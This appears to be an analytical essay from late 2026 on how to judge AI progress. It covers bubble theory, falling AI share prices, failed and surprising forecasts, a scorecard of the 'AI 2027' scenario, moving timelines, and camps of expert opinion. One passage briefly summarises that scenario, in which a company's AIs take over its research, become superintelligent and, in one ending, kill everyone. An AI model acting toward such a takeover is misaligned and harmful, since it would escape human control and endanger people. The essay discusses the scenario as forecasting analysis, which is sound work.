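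In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch examined dozens of technologies and found that many important ones spread without a bubble. They think bubbles depend on how uncertain a technology's future is, whether the public can buy shares in companies devoted to it, how many inexperienced investors there are, and whether a persuasive story attracts them. A bubble therefore doesn't prove that a technology is important. AI in 2026 meets most of these conditions, which would be a reason to expect a bubble even if the models were much less capable.

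Perez's theory also doesn't predict that an AI crash would lead to a golden age. In a 2024 essay, Perez classed AI as a development within the computer revolution, not the start of a sixth revolution. Some investors quote the theory to reassure themselves, but many of those who bought at the peak of earlier booms never got their money back.

### What a fall in share prices tests

AI shares had fallen a long way by late November 2026. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reported that the seven largest American technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in combined value in about six weeks. Even after the recent falls, the Bank of England thought prices looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on companies earning the profits investors expect from AI, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing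 surges* (2026).

A share's price depends on how much profit investors expect, when they expect it, and how much they value future money. Changes in interest rates alone can move the price a great deal. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today at an interest rate of 5%, but only about $51 at 7%. If rates rose from 5% to 7%, a company that expects most of its profits in ten years could lose about a sixth of its value without any change in its products or customers. Interest rates were rising in autumn 2026.

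Investors were also reacting to events that had little to do with the models' abilities. Analysts mentioned local votes to restrict data centres and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. When Huang returned a few days later, Nvidia's shares jumped, then lost almost half of the gain within two days. Investors also worried about debt. Bonds that the AI cloud company CoreWeave had issued in April were trading at about 72 cents on the dollar, which is fairly specific evidence that lenders seriously doubted CoreWeave could repay them in full.

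Share prices contain some information about technology. Mukherjee describes a study by Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two other economists, who compared companies that depend on programmers to different degrees. The researchers estimated from how the companies' shares moved with an index of AI companies that AI had raised the expected value of programmers' productivity by the equivalent of a permanent 32.6% increase. But this estimate reflects what investors believed between November 2022 and December 2025, and investors can be too optimistic, as they were about railways and Lisp machines.

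A share price could fall because investors have learned that customers are cancelling, or that a model can't do what its developer promised. The cancellations or failed tests would then be the evidence, and readers can look for them directly. Without them, a fall shows only that investors will now pay less than earlier buyers did. The same applies to a rally, so people who doubted the technology in November wouldn't need to change their minds just because AI shares recovered in the spring.

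## Forecasts and expert opinion

A share price contains a forecast, but the forecast has no deadline or exact claim that anyone can later check. Experts' predictions are easier to check if people remember the date and wording, but they often leave out both when they repeat a prediction.

### Promises that ran late

In the 1990s many speech researchers thought people would soon talk naturally with computers, and for decades they kept saying it was "a few years away". Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, admits to having made that promise. Bill Gates made it too. In 2005 someone collected his public forecasts, made since 1997, of when speech recognition would become mainstream, and found six different years between 2002 and 2015. Nobody had defined "mainstream". The last date was about right if giving a phone short commands is enough, but all six were too early if it means holding a conversation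 with a machine.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) exaggerates this into a prediction that the profession would no longer exist after five years. But his advice made sense only if hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists, and that hasn't happened. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and demand for them is growing.

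In a June 2026 interview that Townhall quotes, Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. AI made it cheaper to read a scan, so hospitals did more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and spent all his time interpreting images, so he overlooked the rest of what radiologists do. Hinton knew much less about hospitals than about what neural networks could learn to recognize. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians. Technicians operate the scanners and don't interpret the results, so the shortage fits Hinton's first reason but is weak evidence about radiologists.

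### Results that came early

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A year later several systems got perfect scores, as *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports.

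A forecaster who gives many events a 2.3% chance should see about one in 43 of them happen, so one surprise proves little. But the superforecasters also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. They gave the four outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The four results partly reflect the same trend, so they count for less than four independent mistakes. Both groups overestimated progress in another technology, though. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

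Other people thought that AI had stopped improving. GPT-5 disappointed many users when OpenAI launched it in August 2025, and within a week The New Yorker published "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport argued that making models bigger no longer improved them much, and that companies were relying instead on refinements after the main stage of training. He may have been right about size. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out six months before GPT-5. But the refinements turned out to help a great deal. Nearly all of the rise in scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems came after the article, as did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

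Sceptics can also repeat a failed forecast for years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

A few sceptics have made checkable predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts, among other things, that at the end of 2027 AI won't substantially speed up software projects and still won't generate important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident. Even the forecaster Eli Lifland, who co-authored the best-known forecast of very fast progress, agreed with the prediction about breakthroughs in a reply to the post. The Riemann proof arrived 13 months before the deadline, and although a mathematician guided the model, the result wasn't accidental.

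### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a forecast told as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over its programming, then its research, and become superintelligent during 2027. In one ending people slow down in time, and in the other the AIs kill everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was accuracy, and they included many numbers and dates so that readers could check them later.

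The title of AI 2027 is easy to misread. AI 2027 later gained a note explaining that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, gives earlier years 10% in total, and spreads the other 70% evenly over the next twenty years. No other year is as likely as 2027, but the forecaster thinks the event will probably come later. Lifland said in his reply that the scenario was at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he had given progress that fast only about a one-in-five chance.

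| Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best model scored 74.5% | Behind |
| An 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026 | About four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 | Probably behind |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Perhaps 1.7 times for all progress at Anthropic, with wide uncertainty | Possibly ahead |
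| The leading company earns $55 billion a year in 2026 | $68 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate | Ahead |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of two months at most in early 2026 | Wrong |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | Wrong so far |

Benchmark scores rose more slowly than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when the forecast was written, and it had risen by only 2.5 of the expected 13 points. The time horizon prediction comes from the model behind the scenario. Even if the horizon had doubled every two months since spring, it would be about 64 hours by December, roughly half of the predicted three working weeks. But METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long.

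AI's effect on research is the hardest part to score. In February the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, judged that reality was well behind this prediction, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Then METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone sped up progress 1.7 times, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. The 1.7 is a bigger effect than the scenario's 1.9 because the 1.9 covers only software research, while progress also depends on computing power. But METR thought the total speed-up could be as low as 1.3 times, in which case AI's share would be only about 1.2 and reality would probably be behind the scenario again.

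The scenario's predictions about the wider world have had mixed accuracy. Revenue grew faster than the authors expected, but OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months after the fictional leader did. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) name their prediction about public interest in AI as their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. For late 2026, the scenario predicts turmoil in the job market for junior programmers and a 30% rise in the stock market over the year. The evidence on young workers is unclear, and nobody can score the stock market prediction until 31 December.

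The authors combined their scores into a "pace of progress". In February it was about 65%, so a step that the scenario put ten months after publication took about fifteen. Averaging all the predictions equally would have given 75% or 84%, but nearly half of them were about computing power, so the authors, to their credit, averaged by category instead. In August they raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%. However, they had dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the miss on SWE-bench, so progress may not have sped up as much as the two figures suggest.

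Outsiders have also scored the scenario. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), a consultant-style scorecard by someone who works on AI in Hamburg, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track by April. It labelled only four "behind", although the author concedes that most of the capability predictions were running late. Some of the misses may be among the 13 labelled "emerging".

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from forecasters who worked on the original *AI 2027* timelines and expected slower progress than its authors did. They moved their own forecast for superhuman programming from 2032 to 2031, partly because Claude Mythos had learned to find software flaws as a side effect of learning to code. FutureSearch matches this development to a passage in *AI 2027* set in late 2025, which would put reality a few months behind the scenario. The *AI 2027 Tracker* matches it to a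 passage set in early 2027, which would put reality almost a year ahead.

Some of the other matches are loose. In the scenario, the Pentagon gradually expands its contracts with the leading company, and the company later sidelines "AI safety sympathizers" on its staff. In reality, the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic, then labelled it a supply-chain risk because it wouldn't permit certain uses of its models. FutureSearch counts this as a parallel, but almost any quarrel between the government and a safety-focused company would have fitted as well.

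### Forecasts that keep moving

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the scenario's lead author, has several times changed his forecast of when an AI will be so good at programming that a company would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In January 2026 his median was late 2029. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), based on a story in The Guardian, reported that he had changed his mind about humanity's bleak future, and quoted Marcus calling the scenario "a work of fiction". By April his median had moved to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. In August his median was November 2027.

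Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and the forecasters publish their reasons. But a date that moves by two years in seven months was never precise. Lifland's August forecast shows the uncertainty better, with a 10% chance that this milestone arrives by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after October 2070.

In November the group went further. All the authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. METR's findings were the biggest reason for the change. In August, even the group's boldest forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now think has happened. One of their new estimates uses only the simulated futures in which that speed-up occurs. Those futures were very unlikely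 under the group's model, and the authors haven't reached a firm conclusion about why it was wrong. Several simpler methods also point to 2027 or 2028, but some of them use the same METR estimate or Anthropic employees' own reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

Up to autumn 2026, AI progress has mostly followed the order of events in *AI 2027*, but somewhat later than the scenario predicted. The explosive progress it describes is set in 2027, so nobody can judge that part yet.

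### Three camps

Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI on a chart by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Those who see the potential but not the obstacles are "technological determinists", and the essay puts many AI chief executives in this group. Those who see only the obstacles tend to defend existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the "missing quadrant" of the essay's title, which is for people who take both seriously. This slightly favors their own position, since hardly anyone would admit to ignoring either. Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender don't fit easily on the chart because they question the terms of the debate.

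| Camp | What it expects | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who expect superintelligence soon | AI takes over AI research within a few years, and progress speeds up sharply | In 2031 AI companies still depend on large teams of human researchers, although nobody slowed development |
| AI as normal technology | Large changes, over decades, at the speed of institutions | By 2031 hospitals and courts have reorganised most of their work around AI |
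| Critics of the industry's terms | Talk of superintelligence mainly serves the companies, and products keep failing people who rely on them | Trials that the critics helped to design find large benefits where they expected harm |

The argument that superintelligence will arrive soon rests on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research further. METR's report is the best evidence so far that this has begun. The best counterargument is that the loop needs more than the checkable tasks on which METR measured the speed-up. Researchers also have to choose problems worth solving, and models still do badly at open-ended research. Leading proponents are also vague about dates. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave March 2028 as an internal goal for an automated AI researcher, but added that the company might totally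 fail to reach it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" to compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. In a newer essay with Rishi Bommasani, they give the example of medicine, where AI might well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. They also criticise people who stop at that point, and ask how regulators could make trials faster. Radiology supports their view, since Hinton's mistake was to overlook how hospitals would respond.

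The strongest objection is that an AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals or regulators before giving more of its research to agents. If AI improved itself inside a few companies, very capable systems could exist long before most institutions had adapted to today's. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to test for it regularly. If reviewers start accepting research papers that agents write, this camp should expect much faster change.

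Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, meaning that they stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise salvation from AI and people who fear extinction share the industry's picture of an unstoppable, almost magical technology. On this view, anyone debating when superintelligence will arrive has already accepted the companies' description of what they are building. Their best argument is that companies control the evidence, because they choose which tests to publish, keep the records of their agents' failures, and decide what outside evaluators may reveal.

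But some evidence doesn't depend on the industry's vocabulary. The computer check of the Riemann proof would have given the same result whatever people called the system that found it. The proof counts against the common inference that such models can only repackage what people have already written, though it doesn't strictly refute the "parrots" paper, which was about meaning. Bender's objections to how companies use workers and data don't depend on that inference. Pieraccini, who is between the camps, shares many concerns about the limits of language models but still calls them one of computing's most remarkable achievements.

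### Criti-hype

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as dangers. One of his targets was the idea that social media companies can steer people's behaviour almost at will, which is roughly what the companies' salespeople want advertisers to believe.

When news spread that Cox Media Group was selling small businesses an AI service called "Active Listening", many people warned that advertisers were eavesdropping through phones. If the Federal Trade Commission is right, the service never listened to anyone, and the victims were the businesses that bought it. In that case, the warnings made the product sound more powerful than it was and drew attention away from those businesses.

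Criti-hype is a useful label only when the boast a critic repeats is false or unsupported. Someone who warned in spring 2026 that AI would soon find software flaws in large numbers was repeating a claim by Anthropic that turned out to be largely right. Kapoor and colleagues note that some of the industry's strongest critics share its belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. That assumption could be true even though the critics got it from the industry.

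### Whether warnings are marketing

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is an early example of a warning that also advertised a model. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version, which could write a few plausible paragraphs, because it feared misuse. The decision attracted far more attention than an ordinary release would have. OpenAI released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Marketing can also help explain why a company would rather discuss a future superintelligence than its chatbot's mistakes.

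A commercial motive doesn't explain warnings from people who don't sell AI models. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI before he wrote *AI 2027*. Their warnings can bring them attention, but neither man earns money when customers buy a model.

Marketing alone doesn't explain Anthropic's claims about how much its AI speeds up research. A company about to sell shares has a reason to exaggerate the speed-up, but METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic may have wanted to delay admitting that. Because it had reasons both to exaggerate the speed-up and to play it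 down, readers can't tell from its motives which way to correct its figures.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, during the same weeks that METR was finding that his own company had sped up. He could still have been sincere, since someone who wanted everyone to slow down might keep racing for fear of leaving the lead to less careful rivals. Support for a binding rule that delayed Anthropic's own next model would be better evidence of sincerity. Even that would show only what Amodei believes, and finding out whether AI is dangerous would still require tests by people who don't sell it.

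### When to trust a forecaster

The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the questions with known answers, and much more accurate than the public. But individual participants didn't beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it didn't clearly beat the trend. A forecaster who disagrees with a steady trend should therefore have a specific reason.

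A forecaster's published record helps readers judge new forecasts, but a hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how surprising the forecasts were and whether a simple rule would have scored as well. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A forecaster could get a higher hit rate by predicting only that companies will release new models.

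A good record on short-term questions may not carry over to distant ones. In the tournament, participants' accuracy so far had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so neither optimists nor pessimists can yet cite their forecasting scores as support.

Experts deserve most trust on narrow questions in their own field, when they give a date and have a scored record on similar questions. Hinton's remark was too broad, because it covered both what software could see and how many doctors hospitals would need. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists Elon Musk as expecting artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away. But people define the term so differently that he could claim to have been right without convincing anyone else. Kokotajlo and Lifland have defined their 2027 milestone much more clearly.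 They have also said in advance that it depends on nobody deliberately slowing development, so if companies or governments do slow it, a miss will be only weak evidence against them.
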